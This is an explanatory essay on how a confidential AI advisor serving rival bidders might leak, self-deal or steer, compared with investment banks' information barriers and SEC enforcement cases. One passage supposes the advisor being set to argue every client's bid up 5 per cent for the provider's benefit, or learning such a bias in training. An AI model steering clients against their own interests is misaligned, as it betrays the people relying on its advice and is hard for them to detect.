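# Preventing a confidential AI advisor from linking its many clients

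## What would it mean for an AI advisor to link its clients?

A confidential AI advisor is a service, run on a large language model, that people and organisations consult about private business such as a lawsuit or a takeover bid. The *provider* is the company that runs the service, and the *clients* are those who consult it. One provider may have thousands of clients, some of them rivals. Investment banks and law firms have long been in the same position. They use *information barriers*, formerly called Chinese walls, which are rules, access limits and checks that stop confidential information moving between parts of one firm. A newer question is whether an AI service can keep its clients' information as separate, and whether an outsider can check that it does.

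Opponents already consult the same services. Harvey, which sells an AI assistant to lawyers, has more than 3,000 customers, according to its co-founder Winston Weinberg in *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (Ambrogi, 2026). Chambers, which ranks lawyers, quotes a user who was checking the other side's statements with Harvey during a face-to-face negotiation while the other side did the same. Private equity firms also use widely sold AI products. The chief information officer of Charlesbank Capital Partners, which manages more than $22 billion, told Axios (2025) that most of the firm's AI use went through ChatGPT Enterprise, Microsoft Copilot and a finance product called Blueflame AI, all of which a competing buyer could also use. Nothing in these accounts suggests that one client's secrets reached another.

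### Two bidders and one advisor

Suppose that two companies, Alder and Birch, are bidding for a third, Cedar, whose shares trade on a stock exchange. Both consult the same AI advisor from separate accounts, and Alder has told the advisor that it will pay at most £840 million. Cedar's board asks for sealed final offers. Alder offers £840 million, and Birch wins with £842 million. Alder's directors suspect the advisor of using their limit to help Birch. Cedar's shareholders may also have a grievance, because if Birch would have offered £880 million without knowing Alder's limit, they are £38 million worse off.

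The simplest explanation is a *leak*, in which Alder's ceiling reached Birch. Birch may have asked how high a rival was likely to go, and the advisor may have used one of Alder's documents to answer. This would be a breach of confidence even if nobody intended it and Birch didn't know where the number came from.

Alder's ceiling might instead have reached only the provider, in which case the explanation is *self-dealing*. Someone at the provider learns that a bidder will pay £840 million and buys Cedar's shares until the market values the company at close to that sum. Birch, which has been told nothing, sees the share price rise and raises its offer. The provider has breached confidence by using Alder's information for a purpose Alder never agreed to, and loyalty by putting its own profit ahead of its client's interest. Some milder versions are ordinary business. Investment banks such as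 Moelis & Co. and Houlihan Lokey are assembling datasets from the deals they have arranged, and some banks sell data to clients, according to Bloomberg Law's *Banks Mine Decades of Deal History to Feed AI Banking Tools* (2025). Whether such a practice wrongs anyone depends on what the clients accepted and how much a buyer of the data could learn about any single deal.

*Steering* does not require the advisor to use any client's secrets. Suppose each bidder plans to offer about £800 million, and the provider, which owns a stake in Cedar, has set the advisor to argue every bidder up by 5 per cent. Both arrive at £840 million, and Birch adds a little to be safe. Each believed that the advice was in its own interest, so the provider has breached its duty of loyalty to both, even though it shared neither bidder's information. The case is harder to judge if nobody at the provider chose this bias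 and the model learned in training to favour getting deals done. The clients suffer the same harm, but whether the provider is to blame depends on whether it knew about the bias or should have checked for it.

The remaining case is *shared advice*. Cedar's published accounts show a yearly operating profit of £70 million. Alder and Birch each ask what such a company is worth, and the model gives both the same answer of twelve times profit, or £840 million. Alder sets its maximum bid at that figure, and Birch sets its own £2 million higher in case of a tie. Both received honest answers, much as if their finance directors had learned valuation from the same textbook. This may breach neither duty. It can still do damage if the answer is wrong and thousands of clients act on it together, and a provider that knows of such a pattern and keeps quiet is harder to excuse. *Coordinated influence* is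 the general term for advice that moves many clients in a common direction, whether by design, as in steering, or as a side effect of their sharing an advisor.

The matching bids alone are not enough to tell which of these happened. Knowing how Alder arrived at its number helps somewhat. If anyone could get £840 million by applying a common rule of thumb to public accounts, the match is weak evidence of anything. If Alder chose that figure because its bank had privately refused to lend beyond it, shared advice is a poor explanation, and a leak or self-dealing is a better one.

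Lawyers have long treated confidence and loyalty as separate duties. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers confidentiality and conflicts of interest separately. *Agents and Ethical Walls* (Pereyra, 2026) summarises the American Bar Association's model rules, which make the same division: Rule 1.6 protects what a client tells a lawyer, Rules 1.7 to 1.9 limit when a lawyer may act for clients whose interests conflict, and Rule 1.10 extends one lawyer's duties to the whole firm, with some exceptions where the firm has put up an adequate barrier. These rules bind lawyers, but a software company's duties to Alder come mainly from its contract, in which it may promise a good deal about secrecy and very little about loyalty. The division also matters for auditing, because an information barrier only restricts the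 flow of information. Even a perfect one would prevent the leak and much of the self-dealing but not steering or shared advice.

### The parts of the service

How likely each explanation is depends on how the service works. A model's *weights* are the numbers that training sets, and all its clients normally share them. The weights do not change while the model answers a question, so Alder does not alter them by typing its ceiling into a conversation. They would change if the provider later trained the model on its clients' conversations. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a tool may learn from what one user enters and then draw on it in a response to another. OpenAI promises in *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* not to train on business customers' data unless they opt in. Where a provider keeps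 such a promise, the weights cannot carry Alder's ceiling to Birch, though both bidders still get advice from a model with the same habits of valuation.

The *context* is the text a model is given when it writes an answer: the client's question, the conversation so far, any documents, and the provider's standing instructions. Each conversation has its own context, so the model can use the £840 million figure in Alder's conversation but not in Birch's, unless something puts it there. In this one respect, a model is easier to separate than a human adviser. A banker who has heard the figure cannot forget it on request, but the same model given a fresh context starts with no record of Alder. Much of the danger of a leak therefore lies in the ordinary software that fills each context. A provider can also use the standing instructions to put the same sentence into every client's context at once,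 which would be an easy way to steer them.

Most services also store conversations so that clients can return to them. On ChatGPT's business plans, OpenAI keeps chats until the user deletes them, although the owner of an Enterprise workspace can set a limit of 90 days or more. OpenAI cautions that a shorter limit leaves ChatGPT with fewer past chats to refer to. Referring to past chats is a form of *memory*, in which software saves material from earlier sessions and adds it to later contexts. Memory is most useful, and most hazardous, for *agents*, AI systems that carry out long tasks without a person directing every step. Pereyra, a co-founder of Harvey, imagines an agent that picks up a fact while working on Matter A and then moves to Matter B, on the other side of a barrier. He argues that under current ethics rules, the old context contaminates the new work.

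*Document retrieval* has a similar effect. The software searches a store of files and copies the passages that look relevant into the context. Pereyra estimates that an agent told to check one part of a sale contract might pull fifty documents. A misfiled paper, or a company name that appears in two matters, could bring in a document from the wrong matter. A lawyer who opened that document by mistake would probably notice and stop, but the agent would process it. Pereyra has a product to sell that addresses this risk, but the State Bar of California, which has no such product, also warns that poorly configured agents may disclose confidential information across matters. Both are concerned with files inside one law firm, where one system holds many clients' papers. Alder and Birch are separate customers of the provider, so a leak between them would usually require a fault in how the provider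 separates accounts.

A *cache* is a temporary copy of recent work, kept so that the computers don't have to repeat it. If Alder and Birch both submit Cedar's annual report, the service might process it once and reuse the result. The report is public and the reuse is harmless, except that Birch might guess from an unusually quick reply that someone else had recently sent the same document.

The provider's staff may also have access to client conversations, since engineers repair the system and reviewers investigate suspected abuse. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that by default none of the company's personnel can read the business conversations it retains under that policy. A small group of approved reviewers may open conversations in controlled cases, for example when automated systems have flagged them, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Controls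 like these help guard against self-dealing, because employees cannot trade on a figure they never see. However, Alder has only the company's description of these controls.

A client may not know which model it is consulting. *Harvey's strategic evolution*, an essay from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, says that Harvey's founders started from early access to OpenAI's GPT-4. Other specialised products also run on general models made by other companies. Alder's and Birch's lawyers could therefore use different brands and still get their valuations from the same model. The essay attributes part of Harvey's success with law firms to its security and its separation of client matters, though its two writers say they have never tried the product and cannot vouch for it.

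### Why inspection threatens what it protects

Alder's directors cannot resolve their suspicion alone, because they have only half of the record. They can see from their own conversations that they gave the advisor the figure of £840 million. They would need Birch's conversations to see whether that figure appeared in them, or whether Birch got its price from Cedar's accounts. Steering is even harder to detect from one side, because a nudge of 5 per cent looks like ordinary advice in either conversation. Someone would have to compare the two to see that both nudges went in the same direction.

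Providers have had the same difficulty detecting misuse by their own clients. Some business clients had *zero data retention*, meaning the provider does not keep their questions or the model's answers after processing them. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew that option for its most capable models and began keeping the text for 30 days, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations on one forbidden request, hoping that one succeeds, and each may look unremarkable by itself.

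Clients with confidential data objected to Anthropic's data retention requirement. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that financial institutions, healthcare providers and legal firms could not adopt the models on those terms, and that Anthropic changed course within three months, after discussions with more than 100 business customers. Its new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets a client keep the monitoring data in cloud storage that the client controls. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026. OpenAI had announced a similar approach two weeks earlier. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) conceded that some serious risks may show only across several interactions, and previewed a system that would look for them while keeping zero retention. OpenAI would receive a narrowly defined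 safety signal and not the underlying text, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

These systems exist to catch clients who misuse a model, not a provider that misuses its clients, and giving each client control of its own storage may make provider misuse harder to investigate. Storing Alder's and Birch's conversations separately removes one place where their secrets could be combined, but it also removes a place where someone could have compared the advice they received. "Zero retention" also doesn't always mean that nothing is kept. OpenAI lists features that may still store data when the setting is on, and Willing advises buyers to ask about logs, metadata and the safety signals themselves.

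An independent auditor with permission to read everything could search Birch's conversations for Alder's ceiling and compare the advice that each received. But the auditor's staff would then have access to both Alder's ceiling and Birch's plans, and they have other clients and perhaps investments of their own. Across thousands of clients, the auditor would build up a collection of secrets worth far more than any single one. It would need its own information barrier, which somebody would also have to audit.

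Clients would also behave differently if an auditor read every conversation. Under the State Bar of California's guidance, a lawyer must get a client's informed consent before entering the client's confidential information into a tool that may pose material risks to confidentiality. Alder's lawyers might therefore have to ask permission before using the audited service, and Alder could sensibly refuse. Some lawyers already hesitate to use AI. *Can Small-Firm Lawyers Use AI Without Compromising Client Confidentiality?* (Diab, 2026) describes lawyers at small firms who valued ChatGPT and Claude but did not know whether they could upload client documents without violating their duties. An audit that frightened such people away, or led them to tell the advisor less, would deprive them of some of the benefit it was meant to make safe.

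An auditor who reads nothing avoids all this but must rely on indirect evidence, such as access records and tests with invented clients, or take the provider's word. Investment banks faced a similar choice long before AI. They let one small compliance unit, the *control room*, know which confidential deals are under way so it can monitor trading and research in the rest of the bank.

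## How do investment banks keep clients' secrets apart?

Some staff at a large investment bank advise companies on takeovers and raise money for them, so they learn information that is not public. Others trade shares, sell them to investors or publish research about them, and could profit from that information. Bankers call the first group the *private side* and the second the *public side*, and the main information barrier runs between them.

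In the United States, this kind of barrier dates back to a 1968 case in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, accused Merrill Lynch, then the world's largest brokerage house, of fraud over shares in Douglas Aircraft. Time magazine reported that year that Merrill Lynch was arranging a $75 million bond issue for Douglas in June 1966 when it learned that the company's profits were shrinking. Douglas had recently reported earnings of 85 cents a share for the five months to April. On 24 June it announced 12 cents for the six months to May, and within a week its shares fell from about $90 to $64. The SEC's staff said Merrill Lynch had already tipped off 15 of its largest customers, who avoided an estimated $4.5 million in losses by selling early, while it kept buying Douglas shares for other customers without telling them what it knew. Merrill Lynch denied any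 wrongdoing. It had learned of the falling profits legitimately, as Douglas's banker, but it also employed people who could use that information.

Twenty years later, after several more insider trading scandals, Congress made this good practice a legal duty. The provision, now section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act, requires every broker-dealer (a firm that trades securities for itself or its customers) to establish, maintain and enforce written policies "reasonably designed" to prevent the misuse of *material nonpublic information*. Under the Supreme Court's main test, information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The SEC can punish a firm for inadequate policies even if nobody traded on a secret, according to the Practising Law Institute's *Investment Banking Compliance* (2025), a chapter in a handbook for lawyers.

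A barrier can also protect the bank. If a bank buys shares while one of its departments holds a secret about them, an SEC rule from 2000 gives it a defence, provided that whoever decided to buy didn't know the secret and the bank had reasonable policies to keep it that way. Sacks and Blau (2023) explain this in *Investment Banking Compliance*, in an earlier edition of the chapter. Without this defence, a bank advising on dozens of deals might have to stop trading in all the companies involved.

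Section 15(g) does not say what the policies must contain. In a March 1990 report, SEC staff surveyed common practice and left the details to the industry's own regulatory bodies, which set out minimum elements in 1991. These elements are easiest to understand in the order they apply during a deal.

### One bid, from the first call to the announcement

Suppose Alder, which was willing to pay £840 million for Cedar, starts by calling a banker on the private side. One person at the bank now knows that Cedar may receive a bid. The banker may not trade in Cedar's shares, may tell only colleagues who need the information for their work, and should report the call to the control room.

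Bankers must judge how soon to report a possible deal, because companies discuss many deals that never happen. *Protecting Firm and Client Information*, an outline by Barrack, Moskowitz-Hesse and Richards, practitioners from two banks and a law firm, lists among the usual triggers a client's request for a specific proposal and the naming of a specific counterparty. Alder's call included both. *Flows of Confidential and Inside Information* (2015), a review of 16 firms by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, advised banks to log a potential deal as soon as feasible, whether or not the client had hired them. Several of the firms opened a log before they attended any pitch meeting.

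The control room then decides whether the information is material. This is easy for a takeover bid but may be harder for a small bond issue. According to Pinedo (2012), *Good Walls, Better Compliance*, SEC staff have urged banks to write down their reasons even when they decide that something is immaterial, since others may later judge the decision with hindsight. If the control room decides the information is material, it puts Cedar on the *watch list*, a confidential list of companies about which the bank has, or expects to have, material nonpublic information, and records the date and the reason.

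Most of the bank's traders and analysts keep trading Cedar's shares and writing about the company, because very few people can see the watch list. Only those who know about the bid are banned from doing so. But the compliance department now monitors trading and research on Cedar, and if a trader who shouldn't know about the bid suddenly buys a large number of shares, someone will look into it.

More people learn about the bid as work proceeds, because the bank needs staff to value Cedar, arrange loans and draft documents. Everyone relies on the rule of *need to know*, a standard Barrack and colleagues call "somewhat amorphous". Their examples of people who might qualify include supervisors and staff in operations, legal, human resources, risk, finance, tax and IT. If the bank keeps a list of everyone on the deal, it can at least find out later who could have passed information on.

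Physical and computer barriers separate the private side from the rest of the bank. Private-side staff typically work in their own area, behind doors that open only with an approved key card, and their databases are separate from the traders'. Some banks limit a deal's files to approved members of the team, forbid remote log-ins and disable downloads to removable storage. Bankers can also accidentally email a secret to the wrong person. The law firm Proskauer describes banks that switched off automatic completion of addresses and made private-side staff confirm that each message was appropriate to send outside the department. Most banks also read a random sample of emails, and some look more closely when a trade looks suspicious.

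Sometimes the deal team needs help from the public side. Alder may have to sell new shares to pay for Cedar, and sales and research staff know best whether investors would buy them. Telling one of them about the deal is called a *wall crossing*. Compliance staff should approve it beforehand and keep a written record. That person is then under the same restrictions as the deal team. An analyst who has learned of the bid cannot keep publishing opinions of Cedar as usual, so a bank has good reason to delay a crossing as long as it can.

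The bank may also sound out investors outside the bank. It can wait until shortly before the public announcement, ask them to agree to confidentiality, and tell them only a little. Most of the firms that American examiners visited for a 2012 report kept a log of these contacts.

A few senior people sit *above the wall* rather than on one side of it. They run businesses on both sides, or decide whether the bank should risk its own money on a client's deal. Whoever approves a loan of several hundred million pounds to Alder has to know what it is for, and may also oversee the traders who deal in Cedar. Avci, Schipani and Seyhun criticise barriers in their law review article *Eliminating Conflicts of Interests in Banks*, but accept that high-ranking executives must be able to cross them to do their jobs. Reorganising the bank cannot remove this exception, because somebody must be responsible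 for the whole firm.

At some point the control room moves Cedar to the *restricted list*. Staff across the bank must know which companies are on this list, because it limits what they may do. The bank may no longer trade Cedar's shares for its own profit, recommend them or invite customers to buy them, and employees may not trade them for themselves. According to the Corporate Finance Institute's *Restricted List*, a company is listed when a material deal that the bank is working on has become public, or when the bank is working with the company on something that is not yet public, such as a merger.

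After Alder announces its bid, the bank's compliance staff can conduct a *lookback*, examining trades made before the news to see who bought Cedar in time to profit. They look for accounts that had never held the stock, accounts opened recently, and accounts that have traded in several companies on the watch list, which would suggest a regular source inside the bank. A thorough search also covers options, credit default swaps (a form of insurance against a borrower's default) and other instruments whose value depends on Cedar's. An unusual purchase justifies further questions but does not prove a leak. Avci and colleagues quote the law professor Andrew Tuch, who points out that such trades may reflect coincidence or skill and that there is seldom direct evidence that someone passed on information.

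### What the control room knows and what the lists reveal

This system depends on one group of employees, the control group, which Barrack and colleagues describe as the repository of material nonpublic information "from all corners of the Firm". Its staff would be a valuable source for an insider trader, as would an auditor who could read every client's conversations with an AI advisor.

A bank can reduce this danger by limiting what the control room holds. To monitor trading in Cedar's shares, control room staff need the company's name, the dates and a list of who knows, but not the most that Alder will pay. More detail does help them spot suspicious trades, though. If they know that the two boards agreed a price on a Tuesday, they can look for purchases on the Wednesday. Some banks therefore give compliance staff direct access to the systems in which bankers manage their deals, while others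 have the deal team send detailed updates. Direct access makes it harder for bankers to leave something out, but it also exposes more of each client's business to people who are not advising that client.

Banks must also monitor the support and control staff who have access to secrets. They increasingly require these employees to get approval before making personal trades. But Proskauer reports that the email reviews at some of the firms examined for the 2012 report left out the compliance and IT departments, which handled secrets from across the firm.

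The Financial Conduct Authority also criticised one firm whose compliance staff worked in a different city from the business. It criticised other firms where compliance staff were so involved in every transaction that bankers stopped taking responsibility, and warned that these staff could end up monitoring their own work.

The restricted list has a different problem, because the ban itself conveys information. Suppose a bank restricts ten companies in a month, and all but one, Cedar, have publicly announced a merger or a sale of shares. Without being told about any bid, a trader who sees Cedar on the list can guess that one may be coming. Customers may also notice if an analyst who has discussed Cedar for years suddenly declines to.

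Banks usually avoid this by keeping Cedar on the watch list for as long as the deal is secret. The public side then works as normal and reveals nothing, but the bank relies entirely on its barrier, since its traders can still buy Cedar's shares. Restricting Cedar early prevents the bank from trading on the secret but makes the secret easier to guess. A bank can make a restriction less revealing by restricting companies for a variety of reasons. The Practising Law Institute mentions several, including complying with other trading rules and avoiding the appearance of impropriety. This works only if enough of those other restrictions also lack an obvious public explanation.

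Even the watch list can reveal information. If compliance staff ask an innocent trader why he bought Cedar, he learns that they are interested in Cedar. They can avoid this by asking about several companies at once or by waiting until the deal is public, but waiting gives a guilty trader more time.

### What examiners found in 2012

The fullest official account of these arrangements is a report on 19 broker-dealers that SEC staff published on 27 September 2012. The SEC examined six of the largest firms, and the New York Stock Exchange or FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, examined the other 13. Examiners traced where secrets entered each firm, who received them, how the control room learned of them and how the firm checked for misuse.

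The examiners generally found that, since the 1990 report, firms had adopted more formal training, kept better records of wall crossings and involved compliance staff much more in deciding what belonged on the watch list. Most of the remaining weaknesses were at points where information moved without leaving a record.

The first of these was ordinary conversation. Staff who held secrets often talked informally with salespeople and traders, and kept no notes. Firms considered these conversations too numerous to document, so they issued general prohibitions and relied on employees to report their own lapses. This is a serious gap because lists and lookbacks start from a record of who knew what. If a banker mentions Cedar to a trader in a lift, there will be no record that the trader heard about it.

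Executives above the wall had legitimate access to secrets, but some firms neither recorded what they learned nor monitored or restricted them afterwards, even though many of them managed sales and trading. Firms also sometimes carefully documented a wall crossing, in which a trader was given a secret for business purposes, but did no focused review of the trading that followed.

The control room often learned of deals late. Some firms added a deal to a monitoring list only after a client had formally hired them, although the bankers might have known about it for some time. Others removed a company from the list as soon as the deal became public, even if they were still working on it and learning things that the market did not know. Pinedo quotes the staff's finding that no firm reported having a way to detect oral or emailed confidentiality agreements that employees had made without telling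 the control room.

The examiners also found lapses in physical and electronic security. Some private-side offices had glass walls that let passers-by read what was inside. Bidders and lenders read confidential documents in online *data rooms*, and banks gave outside investors individual passwords to them. But the banks had no formal procedure for cutting off investors who had dropped out or for closing the room after the deal. Some did not save the records of who had read what. A few email reviews covered the names of senders and recipients but not the contents.

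The staff also found gaps in oversight at most of the firms. Some did not review trading by large institutional customers or by the bank's own fund managers, and some overlooked secrets the bank learned in other ways, such as from an employee who sat on a company's board.

The SEC (2012) singled out several practices as effective, including monitoring which employees had opened electronic files and checking that key cards and network permissions still matched people's jobs. The staff also approved of systems that notify the control room automatically, so that the bank doesn't depend on a busy banker remembering to call. The examiners assessed controls and did not measure how often secrets leaked, and Pinedo stresses that their report was not a formal finding against anyone. The report is good evidence of where barriers tend to be weak, but much poorer evidence of how much harm followed.

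### Rival bidders at the same bank

The barrier keeps news of the bid away from traders, but it would protect Alder much less if the bank were also advising Birch, because both teams would be on the private side. Bankers call advising both clients *treeing*, and a bank that does it needs a second barrier between the two teams.

The Financial Conduct Authority's review, which concentrated on small and medium-sized firms, suggests that some banks paid less attention to this second barrier. One firm had a small leveraged finance team, which arranges loans for takeovers. It assigned members of that team to competing bidders but did not separate them, adequately limit their access to files or add any surveillance. Another firm said that, where it could, it put rival teams in different offices, or at least on different floors or in different rooms. At some firms, employees discussed live deals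 in meetings of up to 25 private-side staff, including colleagues who had no need to hear about them. All the firms used code names for certain types of deal, but employees often said they could probably work out which companies were involved. The regulator's staff visited ten of the firms for a day each, interviewed employees and followed sample deals through the files. They did no systematic testing, so the review is better evidence of how firms organised their barriers than of whether the barriers worked.

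British rules require a regulated firm to manage conflicts of interest fairly, both between itself and its clients and between one client and another. Under the British approach, several facts that are harmless separately can together become *inside information*, the British and European counterpart of material nonpublic information. This matters for any adviser with many clients. For example, one employee may know that Alder is arranging a large loan, and another may know that its directors have visited Cedar's factory. Neither knows that Alder plans to bid for Cedar, but anyone who hears both facts may guess it.

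The EU's Market Abuse Regulation took effect in 2016, and Britain has kept its own version. It introduced a standard format for *insider lists*, which name everyone with access to a piece of inside information, and requires firms to keep them for five years after the last update. The lists help investigators decide whom to question, but they do not record what those people said to one another.

The Practising Law Institute reports that American regulators and banks increasingly try to control all confidential information, including facts that would not move a share price, because careless handling can break privacy rules or upset clients. Some banks now apply the need-to-know rule to all of it. That comes closer to what Alder would want from a bank that also advised Birch, since a bidder's negotiating plans can be very useful to a rival even if they would not interest an ordinary investor.

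## How have banks' barriers failed, and who found out?

Unlike the SEC's 2012 examination, enforcement cases describe leaks of particular secrets, sometimes minute by minute. But in most of them the firm settled without admitting or denying the SEC's claims, so no court tested the evidence. Section 15(g) covers weak barriers as well as actual misuse, so while the SEC traced trades to a leaked secret in some cases, in others it showed only that someone could have misused one.

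### Access without a reason

Merrill Lynch's traders announced large orders from institutions such as pension funds over an intercom called a *squawk box*. If a fund wanted to buy 400,000 shares, someone in the sales force might know an investor willing to sell. The announcements left out the customer's name, but a large order tends to move the price, so anyone who heard of it early could profit. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith Incorporated* (2009), from 2002 to 2004 several brokers in three branch offices telephoned day traders at other firms and left the receiver beside the speaker all day so the day traders could listen. The day traders paid the brokers in commissions and cash.

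On 5 September 2003, at 11:09 a.m., a Merrill trader announced an order to buy shares in one company. Within about two minutes, at least 15 day traders bought 52,400 shares at an average price of $25.28. Merrill took until 11:48 to buy 405,800 shares for its customer, at a higher average price. Over the same period, the day traders sold their shares at an average of $25.43. They made only $7,798, but they could do the same with the next order.

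Merrill's rules forbade *front running*, which means trading ahead of a customer's order, and told brokers that orders were confidential. But a broker could get a squawk box by asking the telecommunications group, without showing any ability to fill large orders, and nobody kept a list of who had one. In March 2004 a telecommunications consultant warned that branch offices could splice the wire and add speakers unnoticed, and wrote, "We can not police the circuit." When Merrill suspected leaks, the lack of a list hampered its own investigation.

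In 2005 and 2006, the SEC sued people involved in the scheme. Merrill settled in March 2009 and paid a penalty of $7 million, according to the SEC. It also agreed to list everyone with access, have a senior manager review the list every year, and audit the arrangements at least every two years for six years.

Mizuho Securities had a stricter rule on paper. It forbade traders on each of its five share-trading desks to see another desk's orders. One of these desks handled *buybacks*, in which a company buys its own shares on the market. Companies announce a buyback programme in advance but not the days on which they will buy, and many never finish. The SEC (2018) cited research in which companies had completed on average 46 per cent of a programme after one year and 59 per cent after three. Knowing that a company is buying today is therefore valuable to a trader.

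From about December 2012 to December 2014, the head trader on a desk that served hedge funds and other institutions could open the buyback desk's order system from his own workstation. The two desks were on the same floor, within earshot of each other, and colleagues on the buyback desk told him about the day's orders almost every morning. He told his sales traders about the orders, and on several occasions they told customers.

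Traders could reveal who was buying without naming the buyer. Buyback orders usually carry a price condition called "zero plus" or "tick sensitive", so either phrase next to a company's share symbol showed that the company was buying its own shares. In January 2014 one company ordered a million of its own shares on each of four days, up to 9.9 per cent of the day's trading, and a Mizuho sales trader told a hedge fund each time. The following Monday, a manager at the fund asked whether the company was buying again. The fund's trader had not seen it buying that day, and added that the shares were having their worst day in over a month, so by then the fund could learn something even when Mizuho told it nothing.

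Brokers sometimes tell others about an order to find someone who will take the other side. Mizuho rarely needed to, because it sent at least 99.8 per cent of its buyback trades to automated systems at two other brokers. It had also classed the buyback desk as public side, so the tighter rules for private-side staff did not apply there. Mizuho ended the head trader's access in early 2015, shortly after learning of the SEC's investigation. It paid $1.25 million, although the SEC did not allege that anyone had traded unlawfully.

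The SEC could not establish whether anyone at Virtu Americas had looked at client data they were not supposed to see. Virtu carried out orders for large institutions and also traded with its own money, and it told clients that it kept the two businesses apart. In a complaint filed in September, the SEC (2023) alleged that for about fifteen months from January 2018, nearly anyone at the firm could open a database of clients' completed trades, with their names, using one of two generic and widely shared usernames and passwords. A trader on Virtu's own account could have seen that an institution had been buying a share all day, guessed that it would buy more the next day, and bought first. According to the SEC's allegations, as reported in the trade publication Investment Executive, Virtu did not track who opened the data and so could not determine whether any trader had used it.

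Virtu described the problem more mildly, saying it had volunteered during a routine SEC examination that the data was "hypothetically accessible to a broader group of employees than intended" (quoted in Sidley Austin's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update*, 2023). The SEC also accused Virtu of telling clients, some of whom had specifically asked, that only employees who needed the data could see it.

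The case ended in December 2025, when Virtu Americas accepted a $2.5 million penalty over its policies without admitting or denying the allegations. The SEC dropped everything else, including the charge of misleading clients, so no court ruled on that charge (SEC, *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC*, 2025). The clients who asked about the barrier were right to ask but, like Alder with its AI provider, had no way to check the answer.

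### Secrets that escape in conversation

A bank's research analysts rate companies' shares as buys or sells. A change of rating can move the share price, so an analyst who is about to make one holds valuable information. This information is the bank's own forthcoming advice, not something a client confided, and passwords do little to protect it while it is only an opinion in the analyst's head.

In 2006 Goldman Sachs began holding weekly *huddles*, in which analysts shared trading ideas with the firm's traders. The next year it had analysts start calling selected clients with ideas from the huddles. These clients were about 180 hedge funds and investment managers, according to InvestmentNews' *Goldman Sachs to pay $22M to settle analyst huddle claims*, and Goldman considered huddle contributions in analysts' evaluations, which could affect their pay. Goldman was therefore rewarding analysts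 for sharing useful ideas privately while relying on them to withhold their most useful information.

FINRA's *Goldman, Sachs & Co. Fined $22 Million for Supervisory Failures* gives an example from 2008. An analyst told a huddle to expect pressure on companies that depended on consumers and small businesses, including one particular company. The next day the analyst got approval to downgrade that company from "neutral" to "sell", and Goldman published the change. Goldman did not adequately review the discussions to find out whether the remark was a hint about the downgrade or an ordinary view of the economy.

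Goldman also failed to identify and properly investigate jumps in trading volume just before it changed its list of strongest recommendations, and increased trading in its own accounts shortly before it added shares to that list. Massachusetts regulators settled with Goldman over the huddles in June 2011. In April 2012 Goldman agreed to pay $22 million, half to the SEC and half to FINRA. The SEC (2012) charged it with leaving a serious risk uncontrolled, which is easier to prove than that an analyst leaked a rating and a client profited.

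Goldman had faced a similar case in 2003, when it paid a $5 million penalty and over $4.3 million more in profits and interest. That case arose partly because its policies did not specifically cover secrets from outside consultants. Both times, the bank had general rules about confidential information but had not adapted them to a particular source of secrets or a new service. An AI provider could make the same mistake by adding a memory feature to a service without updating its safeguards.

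Deutsche Bank also encouraged its analysts to talk often to customers, salespeople and traders, which they did in morning calls, over squawk boxes and at "idea dinners". The SEC (2016) found that the bank lacked adequate policies to stop them from disclosing views they had not yet published. For years the bank had also failed to preserve messages from its internal chat system properly, which made the investigation harder, and it could not confirm that it had recovered all of the research staff's messages. It paid $9.5 million, which also covered the missing records and a published "buy" recommendation that the analyst privately disagreed with. Germaine (2016) reports in *Deutsche Bank Pays $9.5M Over Chatty Research Analysts* that the bank had paid a $12.5 million fine over similar failings two months earlier.

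### Warnings that nobody put together

Wells Fargo Advisors, a brokerage whose 1.1 million customers are mostly individuals, noticed suspicious trades several times and did nothing. In 2010 a customer of its Miami branch was investing in a fund that planned to buy Burger King. His broker learned of the plan through him, bought Burger King shares and tipped off other customers. Together they made more than $2 million, according to the SEC's charges against the broker.

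The SEC's *In the Matter of Wells Fargo Advisors, LLC* (2014) describes two alerts that supervisors reviewed and closed without action. On 27 August, six days before the takeover became public, a supervisor reviewed an automatic alert showing that one of the broker's customers had 45 per cent of an account in Burger King shares. On 2 September, the day of the announcement, a different supervisor reviewed a similar alert showing that the broker's own account was 47 per cent Burger King. The second supervisor did not know about the first alert, and their unit concentrated on unsuitable investments and bad sales practice.

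Meanwhile, a compliance officer in another unit began reviewing past trading. She found that the broker and three of his customers held the four largest positions in Burger King at the firm, and that they had bought on some of the same days shortly before the news. The broker and Burger King were both in Miami, and the broker, his customers and the buyer were all Brazilian. Wells Fargo's procedures listed the location of the account owner and the company as an example of a red flag, and required a call to the branch if there were any. She decided that none of these facts required a call and closed the review with "no findings".

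Later that month the anti-money-laundering unit looked at a $50 million transfer that the customer was making to invest in the takeover. The broker supplied documents about the investment that dated from before the announcement, and nobody asked how he had got them. Each of the three units had some of the relevant information, but the firm's procedures gave none of them the job of combining it, and did not mention two of them as having any role in detecting insider trading.

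The lookbacks had little chance of working well in any case. One officer was responsible for reviewing trades in more than a million accounts, and by April 2013 at least 40 reviews were overdue, some by as much as ten months. In her log of closed reviews, she often gave no reason beyond "no findings", so managers could hardly tell whether she had followed the procedures. Her supervisors learned that she had reviewed the Burger King trades only in September 2012, when the SEC charged the broker.

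The SEC had already asked for documents of this kind in July 2012, but Wells Fargo did not produce the review until January 2013. By then the officer had added two sentences to the log about takeover rumours and a 15 per cent rise in the share price the day before the announcement. The new text gave the year as 2012, although the announcement was in 2010. The firm dismissed her, admitted the SEC's findings and paid $5 million. The SEC had never before charged a brokerage with failing to safeguard secrets that came from its own customers. Auditors should give little weight to a record that its author can rewrite two years later.

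### When the bank gains from the leak

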